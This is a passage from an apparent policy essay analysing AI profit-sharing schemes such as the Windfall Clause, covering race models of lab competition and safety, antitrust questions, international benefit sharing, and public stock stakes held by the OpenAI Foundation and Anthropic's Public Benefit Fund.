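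The size of the handicap depends on the rates. Suppose two firms are each worth $1 trillion, and half of that comes from the chance of a windfall. If one of them signs a schedule that takes 9.8% of windfall profit, as the 2020 brackets do in the 2060 example, its value falls by 4.9%, and it must sell 5.3% of itself instead of 5% to raise $50 billion. If the schedule took half of the windfall, it would have to sell 6.7%. The 2020 report suggested that signatories could protect new investors by paying the public in stock, although Larks doubted that this would help.

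The gap could widen after a windfall arrives. The firm in the 2060 example would pay out $488 billion a year that a rival with the same profit that had not signed could spend on research and data centres.

### A model of the race

Sharing the prize also changes how hard firms compete for it. Bova, Müller and Harack studied this effect in a model they published in 2021 and have since updated. They added a Windfall Clause to an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which firms race to build transformative AI:

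1. Each firm has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ.
2. Each firm chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is c − s.
3. The firm with the highest score wins.
4. The winner avoids disaster with probability s. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing.

A firm values winning at 1 and disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the firm's payoff is 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. At e = 0, the firm doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as disaster.

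Under the Clause, the winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize. Donation enmity, d, measures how much firms dislike the causes that receive the money. When d is 0, firms value the donation as much as keeping the money, and when d is 1, they find it as bad as disaster.

| Outcome | Payoff without the Clause | Payoff with the Clause |
|---|---|---|
| The firm wins and avoids disaster | 1 | 1 − τd |
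| A rival wins and avoids disaster | 1 − e | 1 − τd − (1 − τ)e |
| Disaster | 0 | 0 |

When firms know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is. Call its lead over the runner-up Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. The runner-up gains by doing so if (s − Δ)(1 − τd) is more than s(1 − τd − (1 − τ)e). The leader can therefore afford safety of

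s = Δ(1 − τd) / (e(1 − τ)),

up to a maximum of 1. Without the Clause this is simply Δ/e. If every firm signs, any donation makes an unsafe race safer, provided the firms prefer the donation to disaster. The winner has less to gain, and the runner-up knows that part of the prize will go to the causes and not to its rival.

Suppose there are two firms, the lead is 0.25, enmity is 0.5 and donation enmity is 0.4.

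| Share of the prize given away | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 60% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 62.5% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both firms gain from signing because their better chance of surviving to enjoy the prize more than makes up for their smaller share of it. The leader does best by sharing 62.5%, the smallest percentage that removes all the risk. Sharing more would cost it money without making it any safer.

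### When does joining pay?

Firms that sign early don't yet know who will lead. Bova and colleagues show that, in this case, a Clause giving away the whole prize removes all the risk, and that a firm gains by joining if its donation enmity is below 1 minus its expected payoff without the Clause. The table uses a maximum capability μ of 2.

| Race without a Clause | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff per firm | Joining pays if donation enmity is below |
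|---|---|---|---|
| 2 firms, enmity 0.5 | 23% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 firms, enmity 0.5 | 32% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 5 firms, enmity 0.5 | 45% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 firms, enmity 0.9 | 38% | 0.34 | 0.66 |

Signing is more often in a firm's interest as the race becomes more dangerous. With three or more firms, a firm may sign even if it would rather see a rival win than fund the causes that the shared profits would support.

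If a Clause gives away everything, the leader would often want to withdraw after learning its position. In the two-firm race with donation enmity of 0.4, the leader gets 0.6 under the Clause but would do better without one whenever its lead is more than 0.3, which happens in 72% of races. In 56% of races, the lead is so large that the leader would be perfectly safe without the Clause. Bova and colleagues also conclude that the commitment is credible because firms would rarely want to withdraw, which is too strong for this kind of Clause.

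The conclusion depends on a comparison with the terms firms would accept once they knew their positions in the race. Those terms could be much weaker, and in a race that is already safe, the best Clause for the leader gives away nothing. An early commitment must therefore be legally binding, because the leader will often regret it.

### If only one firm signs

Bova and colleagues assume that the Clause binds every firm, so their results don't directly resolve the worry about unbound rivals. We can apply the same reasoning to a race in which only one firm has signed. The table does this for the earlier example, with half of the prize given away.

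| Who has signed | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Both firms | 80% | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Only the leader | 56% | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Only the runner-up | 67% | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The runner-up does better by signing, whatever the leader does. The leader does better by not signing, even though it prefers a race in which both have signed to one in which neither has. If the firms choose separately, the leader, which is the firm most likely to earn the windfall, would stay out.

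The model has no investors, and adding them makes signing alone look worse. If investors' reluctance cut the lead of a leader that signed alone from 0.25 to 0.20, the chance of avoiding disaster would fall from 56% to 44%, which is lower than if no firm had signed.

A conditional clause, which binds a firm only when enough of its rivals have signed, addresses both problems. If the leader in the example refused to sign, the Clause would bind nobody and the leader would get 0.50 instead of 0.67. Signing would give it 0.64, so it would sign. Investors would also have little reason to value a firm less for signing early, since it would owe nothing until enough of its rivals had signed too.

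The hard part is deciding how many rivals must sign. If the Clause requires three of the four leading firms, each would like to be the fourth, which would benefit from the safer race without paying. If it requires all four, any one of them can block it or demand better terms. A threshold based on computing capacity, such as 90% of the total used to train the most advanced models, would let small firms stay out but not a large one. The parties would also need a rule for a strong newcomer, such as lowering every signatory's rate until the newcomer joins.

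In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed another way to encourage people to contribute to public goods. The organiser of a conditional pledge pays those who signed if too few others do, so signing is worthwhile either way. A foundation could offer AI firms a similar payment, though it would have to be large to interest a trillion-dollar company.

### What if the windfall is safe?

In the model, a firm gains from signing mainly because the Clause makes disaster less likely. But a firm might earn a windfall from a product that carries no such danger. When every race carries the modelled risk, joining the two-firm Clause benefits only firms with donation enmity below 0.42. That limit would fall to 0.34 if half of all races were harmless, and to 0.25 if all were. Some firms would still sign even then, because each has an even chance of losing and would rather the money went to the causes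 than to its rival.

An executive's beliefs about the danger matter as much as the danger itself. An executive who thinks disaster is impossible will consider only the lower limit, however dangerous the race is, so the people most willing to cut safety may be the hardest to persuade.

Most of the benefit in the model also depends on giving away far more than the 2020 brackets require. With donation enmity of 0.4, a Clause that takes 9.8% of the prize lowers the chance of disaster in the two-firm race from 23% to about 22%, while giving away half lowers it to 15%. The brackets could still raise a great deal of money, but they would do little to make a race safer.

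### How large must the share be to slow a race?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar conclusion with a separate model, in which each of three labs decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab's payoff is a basic value that it keeps whoever wins, plus a chance at a prize for commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any lab destroys everything for all three.

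A lab speeds up until one more month of delay would reduce the total risk by

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's numbers (three labs, r of 0.25%, κ of 7.5% and π of 0.5), the result is 8.3%. A common rule that set the same pace for every lab would slow them until a month of delay was worth only 0.25%.

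Taking two-thirds of the prize while leaving the basic value alone would halve π to 0.25. The labs would cut the share of computing they use for capability research from 50% to 8%, and the transition to AI that outperforms top human experts would take about 29 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. Judging by the cases Gan reports, taking only 9.8% of the prize would lower that chance by two or three percentage points.

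These figures describe an assumed scenario. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the labs would spend half their computing on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead, competition for the prize would explain less of the gap between racing and a common rule, and sharing the prize would probably achieve less.

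Whether profit sharing slows a firm also depends on the shape of the schedule. A flat share of all profit would not slow the labs in Gan's model, just as a flat tax on profit does not change how much a firm automates. It also would not slow the two firms modeled in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

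A schedule that takes a rising share of profits can change how fast a firm advances. In the simplest version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a fixed risk applies whenever AI is more capable than existing safety measures can handle. Two equally advanced firms do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing if that risk exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety progress relative to a firm's top speed and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms advance at top speed. If g is 0.5 and profits grow by 20% a year, the risk must exceed 10% a year. A schedule steep enough to halve the growth of the profit a firm keeps would lower that threshold to 5%. Even when restraint is better for both firms, each must trust the other to hold back, and Fudenberg and Koh find that trust harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities.

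In Gan's model, if a single lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

### Who controls the money

The analysis so far has assumed that both firms value the funded causes equally. Larks argued in a later essay that in practice the winner's chief executive might choose the causes. Ordinary shareholders would then lose a large part of the profit, and the chief executive would control a fund worth trillions for favoured projects, including political ones. A rival with opposite politics would have more reason to race. Many rival executives also own shares in each other's companies through retirement funds, so they would gain less if a competitor won.

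Suppose that in the race model, whichever firm wins gives half of the prize to causes it values as highly as its own profit, and the other firm dislikes those causes almost as much as disaster (a donation enmity of 0.9). The chance of avoiding disaster then falls from 50% to 36%. If the causes are neutral and donation enmity is 0.4, the chance rises to 80% instead.

Readers of the essay suggested several safeguards:

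- **Board oversight:** Larks thought this would stop gross abuse but little else, because founders of technology companies often control their boards.
- **Distribution by shareholders in proportion to their holdings:** Larks agreed that this would reduce the incentive to race, but thought the Clause would then differ little from paying dividends.
- **An independent trust:** the 2020 report already proposed that the money go to a trust outside the developer's control. Larks replied that no firm seemed to have set up a legally binding one, and that management would probably influence who ran it.

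Larks's remedy was for all firms to name the same beneficiaries in advance. This would make the essay's argument much weaker, since losing the race would no longer mean that a rival decided where the money went. The schedule should therefore also count a firm's signature towards the activation threshold only if the firm's money goes to the agreed recipients.

### Would an agreement between firms be legal?

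The best remedies so far require competitors to act together, which antitrust law may not allow. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits and harms of others, an approach called the rule of reason. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, warns that courts could automatically condemn a promise between AI labs to slow down because it limits output.

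An agreement to share profits with the public doesn't set prices or output, but courts have been hostile to some forms of profit sharing. For example, the only two daily newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, pooled their profits, divided them by a fixed ratio, and set prices jointly. In *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the pooling reduced their incentive to compete and broke the law.

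The Clause differs from a fixed profit pool between newspapers in two ways. The money goes to the public, not to rivals, and a firm in the 20% bracket still keeps 80 cents, before tax, of each dollar of profit it wins from a competitor. A newspaper in a fixed pool gained nothing by taking a dollar of profit from the other. But this second difference shrinks as the rate rises. At rates high enough to calm a race in the models, the Clause would leave firms with much less reason to compete, and the signatories might have said publicly that this was the purpose.

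The Ninth Circuit's *California v. Safeway, Inc* (2011) is more encouraging. Before a strike in 2003, rival grocery chains in Southern California agreed that any chain whose share of their combined sales rose during the strike would pay the others 15% of the extra revenue. That was roughly all the profit on those sales, and one chain paid $146 million. The court refused to exempt the deal from antitrust law, but also refused to condemn it without a fuller analysis, and gave no opinion on how that analysis would turn out. The deal lasted only a few months, whereas a Clause might last for decades.

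AI companies already face this kind of claim. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they illegally agreed to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the consumers built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver.

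The companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), but they seem unlikely to get it soon. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging" (Mondaq, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption for safety cooperation, though many wanted the agencies to publish guidance.

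Firms could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement. A profit-sharing schedule would probably be easier to clear than an agreement on speed, because each firm could still set its own prices and pace of development. The letter would not stop private lawsuits, a limit Mondaq notes for agency guidance in general. Firms could also reduce the risk by having an independent body write the schedule and by not discussing their plans with each other. A condition that refers to rivals' signatures would still raise the question of whether the firms had agreed.

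### A schedule imposed by law

Legislation avoids this difficulty because firms don't have to agree with each other. Investors can't escape the obligation by backing a domestic rival, and no firm can hold out for better terms. In most cases, American companies can also lobby jointly for such a law without breaking antitrust rules. But the law can be repealed, and it reaches foreign developers only through their business in the country that passes it.

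A recent voluntary agreement leaves a gap that a law would have to fill. In September 2026, six companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks them to audit their safety controls. The accord does not change the prize for winning the race. It also sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan finds that it leaves the incentive to race unchanged.

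### Sharing between countries

Even if a schedule bound every American firm, those firms would still compete with Chinese developers. Writers on international agreements have proposed sharing benefits to encourage states to join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, discusses offering AI resources and technology to countries that are not at the frontier. It also describes a proposal for certified countries to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A profit-sharing treaty could use both inducements, paying members from the fund and limiting non-members' access to members' markets.

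The leading country is the hardest to attract, just as the leading firm was in the race model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a treaty can be worthwhile even for a state with an 80% chance of winning. Suppose an equal agreement is worth 1 to that state, losing is worth nothing, and racing carries a 20% chance of catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5, or 0.96, so the state should join. If winning is worth 2, racing is worth 1.28, so the other side would have to offer concessions that raise the value of the agreement above 1.28. These might include letting the leader pay a lower rate into a common fund.

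What a country shares matters as well as how much. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which a lagging country agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology in return for the leader's other technical discoveries. When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too wide nor too narrow. Sharing knowledge can narrow that gap and bring the lagging country closer to the technology it has promised not to build.

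Money is easier to share because handing it over doesn't directly transfer the technology. It also suits a schedule that pays only after a breakthrough, when a country that has held back will most want its share. But a government that fears military defeat may not accept money in place of power, and the leader can stop paying once its rival is too far behind to restart the race.

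## Should the public's share be paid in cash or in company stock?

Under the 2020 brackets, a firm pays cash out of each year's profit. It could instead give the public a single block of its shares, and the public would then gain as any other shareholder does. OpenAI and Anthropic have already begun plans of this kind.

### How a block of shares works as a schedule

An investor who owns 5% of a company receives 5% of every dividend, and 5% of the price if someone buys the whole company. A 5% stake is therefore a profit-sharing schedule without thresholds, with marginal and average rates both equal to 5% of after-tax profit, however much the firm earns.

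The table compares blocks of shares with the 2020 brackets, assuming a $128 trillion world economy and a firm that pays 21% tax. It counts the public's whole share of after-tax profit, whether paid out or reinvested.

| Annual pre-tax profit | 2020 brackets | 5% of the shares | 50% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | $4 billion | $40 billion |
| $500 billion | $4 billion | $20 billion | $198 billion |
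| $1.28 trillion | $12 billion | $51 billion | $506 billion |
| $2.56 trillion | $268 billion | $101 billion | $1,011 billion |
| $5 trillion | $756 billion | $198 billion | $1,975 billion |

The 5% block of stock raises more than the brackets until profit reaches about 1.2% of GWP, or $1.5 trillion a year, and less after that. It therefore does better in the scenarios where the public needs the money least. A 50% block raises more than the brackets until profit reaches about 30% of GWP.

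Paying in stock also removes most of the work of measuring profit. Each share receives the same dividend, so a company can't underpay the public without underpaying its other investors, who can sue. If the company splits in two, a holder of 5% gets 5% of both halves, so splitting doesn't reduce the public's share.

A block of shares also discourages investment less than a high rate on profit does. In Larks's example, a project with a 20% return left investors with only 5% after corporate tax and a 50% Clause payment. A fund that owned half the company would bear half the project's cost and receive half the proceeds, so the other shareholders would earn 15% on their share of the investment, as they would without the fund.

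In exchange, a public paid in stock bears the risk that the share price will fall. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, their first day of trading, and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. The 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's fund were worth $94 billion at the opening price and $74 billion at the later closing price.

Shares provide no money to spend until the company pays a dividend or the holder sells. Selling a large block takes time, and Anthropic's fund holds almost as many shares as the 980 million in the company's record public offering. If the fund sold everything at $87.64 and the price later rose tenfold, the public would miss out on about $670 billion, but if the fund kept its shares and the company failed, the public would get nothing.

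### Dilution

A company usually creates a block of stock for the public by issuing new shares, which reduces the percentage of the company that existing holders own. This is called dilution. Suppose a company worth $1,000 has 100 shares, each worth $10. To give a fund 5%, it issues 5.26 new shares. The company is still worth $1,000, but each share is now worth $9.50, so the existing holders are $50 poorer although no cash has left the business. To give a fund 50%, the company would have to double the number of shares.

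A company's accounts can record what its giving would cost shareholders even if it pays no cash. According to Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, the figures Anthropic gave prospective investors included a non-cash expense showing this cost.

Later share issues dilute the fund too. Anthropic set the size of its block at 5% of its fully diluted shares on 30 June, a count that includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company then expected to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a simultaneous private sale. If all the buyers paid the $83 offer price, the company issued about 1.4 billion new shares, which cut the fund's stake to about 4.6%. The fund did not lose money, because its smaller stake was in a company with more cash.

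Paying staff in stock is harder to judge. If a company gave its employees new shares equal to 3% of its existing stock every year, a 5% public stake would shrink to 3.7% in ten years. Whether this left the public worse off would depend on whether the employees' work was worth the shares.

A contract could prevent dilution by guaranteeing the fund a 5% stake forever. For every $100 billion of new shares the company sold, it would have to give the fund about $5 billion of stock for nothing. New investors would foresee this and pay less for their shares, so the guarantee would work like a 5% tax on raising money. AI developers raise a great deal of money, and a rival without such a guarantee would not pay this tax.

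### Are cash and stock interchangeable?

Larks doubted the 2020 report's suggestion that paying in stock would protect a signatory's new investors, because a company can easily turn one form of payment into the other. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling new shares, and one that owes $1 billion in stock can give the fund the shares and spend $1 billion buying back others. The existing owners are $1 billion poorer in both cases.

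If a schedule collects 20% of windfall profit, investors should hardly care whether the company pays in cash or in shares of equal value. But a one-time grant of 5% of a company differs from any fixed sum of cash, because its value keeps changing after the grant. The more important choice is therefore whether to base the public's share on each year's profit or on ownership.

Cash and stock also differ in smaller practical ways. A developer that needs all its cash for data centres can pay in stock without slowing down. It could instead sell the same shares to raise cash, but it would have to pay bankers to do so. Stock may also carry voting rights. Larks noticed that many technology companies leave stock-based pay out of the earnings they advertise, and that investors often accept this. Investors might therefore underestimate the cost of a payment in stock for a while.

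The 2020 report also suggested that signatories might be able to issue new shares that ranked ahead of the public's claim. Larks pointed out that a higher rank helps mainly in a bankruptcy, when the Clause would owe nothing anyway, but investors worry about what they will give up if the company succeeds.

Another option is to exempt new shares from the Clause. Suppose a company with 80 shares signs and later issues 10 more. If the Clause takes at most 50% of the profit belonging to the original shares, the top rate on the whole company's profit falls to 50% × 80/90, or 44.4%. This would fully protect new investors, but the company could escape almost all of its obligation. Larks described a start-up whose three founders sign, then raise several rounds of venture capital and pay their staff in stock. By the time it goes public, the Clause might cover only 1% of the shares, and the company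 could reduce that further by selling new shares to buy back the original ones.

O'Keefe replied that feedback received since the report favoured a different design, in which the company would issue a class of shares at signing that ranks below ordinary stock and is worth little at the time. A trust would hold these shares.

The rank of the shares affects how much the grant costs the other owners. Suppose a company has a 99% chance of being worth $200 billion in ten years and a 1% chance of being worth $10 trillion. Discounted at 10% a year, it is worth about $115 billion today. Suppose it gives a trust a class of shares that receives 20% of any value above $5 trillion. That class would collect $1 trillion after a windfall and nothing otherwise, so it is worth about $3.9 billion today, or 3.4% of the company. To collect the same $1 trillion from ordinary shares, the trust would need 10% of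 the company, which would cost the other owners $11.5 billion today.

Low-ranking shares still cost investors whatever the trust can expect to receive, but they concentrate that cost in the scenarios the Clause was written for. Issuing more ordinary stock would not shrink the trust's claim, because the claim is on the value of the whole company. The trust would also already own its shares when the windfall came, so it would not have to ask a newly rich company for them.

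### The OpenAI Foundation's stake and warrant

OpenAI's arrangement combines an ordinary block of shares with a further claim if the company is extremely successful. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a business to raise money. In September 2025, OpenAI's chair, Taylor, announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit would keep control of the business and receive a stake worth more than $100 billion. Taylor argued that the plan would let the company raise the capital it needed and that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the company.

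OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion when investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion. The stake replaced the nonprofit's right to any profit above OpenAI's former cap on investors' returns.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to obtain more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That requires average growth of about 16.6% a year. OpenAI called the additional equity "significant" but gave no number when it announced the deal.

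The warrant makes the schedule steeper at the top, as the low-ranking shares would, but its single trigger creates a cliff. A warrant for 5% of a company worth $5 trillion at the end of the 15 years would give the Foundation about $250 billion if the share price finished just above ten times its starting level, and nothing if it finished just below. If the warrant instead paid out gradually between, say, five and fifteen times the starting price, nobody would have a reason to fight over small differences in the final price.

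The Foundation is a separate legal entity that owns its shares, so OpenAI can't simply take them back. It also appoints the directors of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, attached conditions before allowing the restructuring. The separation is less complete in practice, because almost the same people sat on both boards when the structure began.

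No schedule sets when the OpenAI Foundation must turn its stake into money for the public. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, AP, 2026) reports that the Foundation promised $1 billion this year. That is less than 1% of the value of its original stake. Paying out 5% a year, the legal minimum for US private foundations, would come to $6.5 billion. OpenAI plans to go public next year, which would make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares.

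### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its fund on 18 October 2026 and has since contributed 846.8 million shares to it. More unusually, the board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, so the public's percentage could grow with that value.

Anthropic did not name the baseline in its announcement. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch report that the baseline is the $83 offer price. That would put the next step at $124.50 a share, 42% above the price on 23 November.

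It is unclear from the wording whether each later step is 50% above the previous step or adds another 50% of the original baseline, which would put the steps $41.50 apart.

| Steps completed | Fund's stake | Value needed if steps compound | Value needed if steps are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | $83 a share | $83 a share |
| 1 | 7% | $124.50 (1.5 times the baseline) | $124.50 (1.5 times) |
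| 2 | 9% | $186.75 (2.25 times) | $166 (2 times) |
| 5 | 15% | $630 (7.6 times) | $290.50 (3.5 times) |
| 10 | 25% | $4,786 (57.7 times) | $498 (6 times) |

If the steps compounded, the fund would reach 25% only when Anthropic was worth about 58 times its baseline. From a baseline of $1.5 trillion, that is about $86 trillion, or two-thirds of what the world produces in a year. With equal steps, the fund would reach 25% when the company was worth $9 trillion. At that value, compounding steps would give the fund only 13%, a difference of about $1.1 trillion.

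The published terms do not settle the question. When Anthropic announced the fund, Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* noted that the company had not explained how it would calculate the milestones or whether the stake had a ceiling. On 23 November, Canelakes reported that the company would disclose more about the milestones in the coming months.

The totals also depend on whether gains are measured by the company's value or its share price. The announcement refers to the company's value, but the reported baseline is a share price. If Anthropic sold new shares for $750 billion at the offer price, its total value would rise by 50% although no shareholder had gained anything. The share price, adjusted for stock splits and dividends, is the better measure.

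The fund's final stake also depends on how the company creates the 2%. Issuing new shares each time would dilute the fund's earlier holdings along with everyone else's. Ten additions, each equal to 2% of the enlarged company, would bring the stake to 22.4% instead of 25%. It would take twelve additions to pass 25%, and with compounding the company would have to be worth about 130 times its baseline.

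Each addition also creates a small cliff. When the company reached 1.5 times its baseline value, or about $2.25 trillion, the board could move $45 billion from other shareholders to the fund in one decision. Smaller, more frequent additions would avoid this. For instance, the fund could receive 0.2% of the company's stock each time the company's value rose by about 4.1%. Ten such increases compound to about 50%.

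Like any threshold based on a firm's own past value, these steps are not adjusted for growth in the world economy. If Anthropic's share price only kept pace with 30% annual economic growth and 2% inflation, the company would reach a new compounding step about every 17 months, and the fund could hold 25% in a little over 14 years.

Anthropic's board decides whether to make each addition, so only the first 5% of the schedule is firm. The board might decline an addition for a good reason, such as a need to raise money quickly, or simply because shareholders objected. A binding version would require the additions but let the board postpone one for a limited time.

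### What it means that Anthropic owns the fund

Anthropic's fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares it holds belong to a part of Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation's shares belong to a separate charity. The public doesn't own any of the Anthropic fund's assets until the fund gives them away.

Outside shareholders still own the whole company, including the fund and the shares inside it, so they lose value when the fund donates the shares, or sells them and donates the money. If Anthropic closed the fund and cancelled its shares instead, every other holder's percentage would rise by about a twentieth. The investors who bought at $83 presumably expected the company to keep its word and priced the shares accordingly.

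The structure also gives the public no vote, because Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary it controls. Anthropic would pay dividends on the shares to its own subsidiary, and even cash from selling them would stay within the company until the fund spent it.

Control therefore rests with Anthropic's board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally has the power to elect a majority of the directors. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters. The trust is a safeguard because the trustees don't gain when the company keeps the shares. But the directors they elect must balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests.

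Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future" than an immediate act. Similarly, Anthropic can't claim a tax deduction until the shares reach a public charity. An LLC also has no minimum payout and has to disclose less than a private foundation, which would have to distribute about $3.7 billion a year if it held $74 billion.

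Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of seeking public favour while keeping control. Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but found it too abstract to judge.

Anthropic answers that an LLC can switch between kinds of giving, such as large grants to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people, and says that it won't use any of the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Mittendorf agrees that a charity could not make some of those direct payments. Anthropic has also promised to say more about the fund's governance. Flexibility is a good reason not to fix the recipients yet, but Anthropic could have kept that flexibility while giving the shares to an independent trust with broad purposes.

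The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceX, recommended "giving the shares directly to the public". Musk has promised one SpaceX share to every child in America next year, a gift that Reuters valued at about $11 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge*. If Anthropic divided its fund among the same 72 million children, each would get about 12 shares, worth a little over $1,000. Nobody could take the shares back. But families who needed money would sell first and miss most of any windfall.

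Anthropic's other giving is also in stock. The company matches the shares that employees pledge to charity by as much as three to one, and Canelakes cites an estimate that the match could be worth $53 billion at $95 a share. Anthropic puts the total for public purposes at roughly 20% of its shares, including the founders' revocable personal pledges.

### The 5% and 50% public stakes

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own terms, but a law could set one percentage for every large developer. Pollard and Grantham-Philips report that in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people. By July, Sam Altman was suggesting that each leading company contribute a 5% stake. He has talked to lawmakers of both parties, but his idea doesn't require any company to contribute.

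Collecting stock from every leading company, rather than just one, reduces the risk that the public's fund has no stake in the eventual winner. If four equally strong developers compete and one takes the whole market, a fund that owns 5% of one developer has a one in four chance of owning part of the winner, while a fund that owns 5% of all four is certain to.

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would go ten times further, with a one-time transfer of 50% to a government-managed fund. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

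The size of the block makes a large difference, but neither version would pay for a basic income soon. Suppose the scheme covered five companies worth $1.5 trillion each and the fund paid out 4% of its value every year.

| Stake | Value of the fund | Value per American | Annual payment per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $375 billion | $1,100 | $44 |
| 50% | $3.75 trillion | $11,000 | $440 |

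The fund would need about $80 trillion to pay every US adult $12,000 a year at the same rate. Even the 50% fund would reach that size only if the companies became about 21 times as valuable. One advantage of a one-time transfer is that nobody would have to set a new rate if that happened.

Sanders's bill would impose its main cost at once. Halving the value of existing shares would halve what employees own, so the companies would probably have to issue more stock to keep them. Existing companies would still have reason to build, because a fund that owns half the company also pays half the cost of new projects. People would have less reason to start companies, because they would expect to give up half of any that succeeded. Investors might also doubt that the transfer would happen only once. If they expected a 10% chance each year of another 50% levy, they would want about 5 percentage points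 more annual return.

A levy that covered only companies worth more than, say, $100 billion would also create a cliff at that threshold, unless it applied only to the value above it.

Opponents could also argue in court that the government was taking property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. Supporters could answer that the levy was a tax payable in stock, although the Constitution also restricts some taxes on property. A voluntary grant of stock avoids this dispute.

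| Plan | Who would hold the shares | What is binding | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation: about 26% at the start, plus a warrant | A separate charity that controls the company | The Foundation owns the stake and the warrant, but no timetable for spending is fixed | In place since October 2025 |
| Anthropic's fund: 5%, plus 2% steps | A subsidiary of Anthropic | The company has contributed the 5%, but the steps are optional | In place, with governance still undisclosed |
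| 5% from each leading company | A public fund | Nothing | Under discussion |
| Sanders's bill: 50%, once | A government-managed fund | Nothing unless it becomes law | Introduced in June 2026, not passed |

### Would a government shareholder regulate well?

A government that owned shares in AI companies would also regulate them, and strict rules could reduce the value of its own holdings. If a safety rule cut the value of the covered companies by $400 billion, a public fund that held 5% of them would lose $20 billion, and one that held 50% would lose $200 billion. If the fund sent money to every citizen, voters would also have a small financial interest in weak rules. For example, if the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, the $200 billion loss would reduce each American's payment by about $23 a year.

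The government already has a financial interest in company profits because it taxes them at 21%. A 5% stake would add modestly to that interest. A 50% stake would more than double it, and the loss from a rule that hurt profits would show up in the share price on the day the government announced the rule, long before tax receipts fell.

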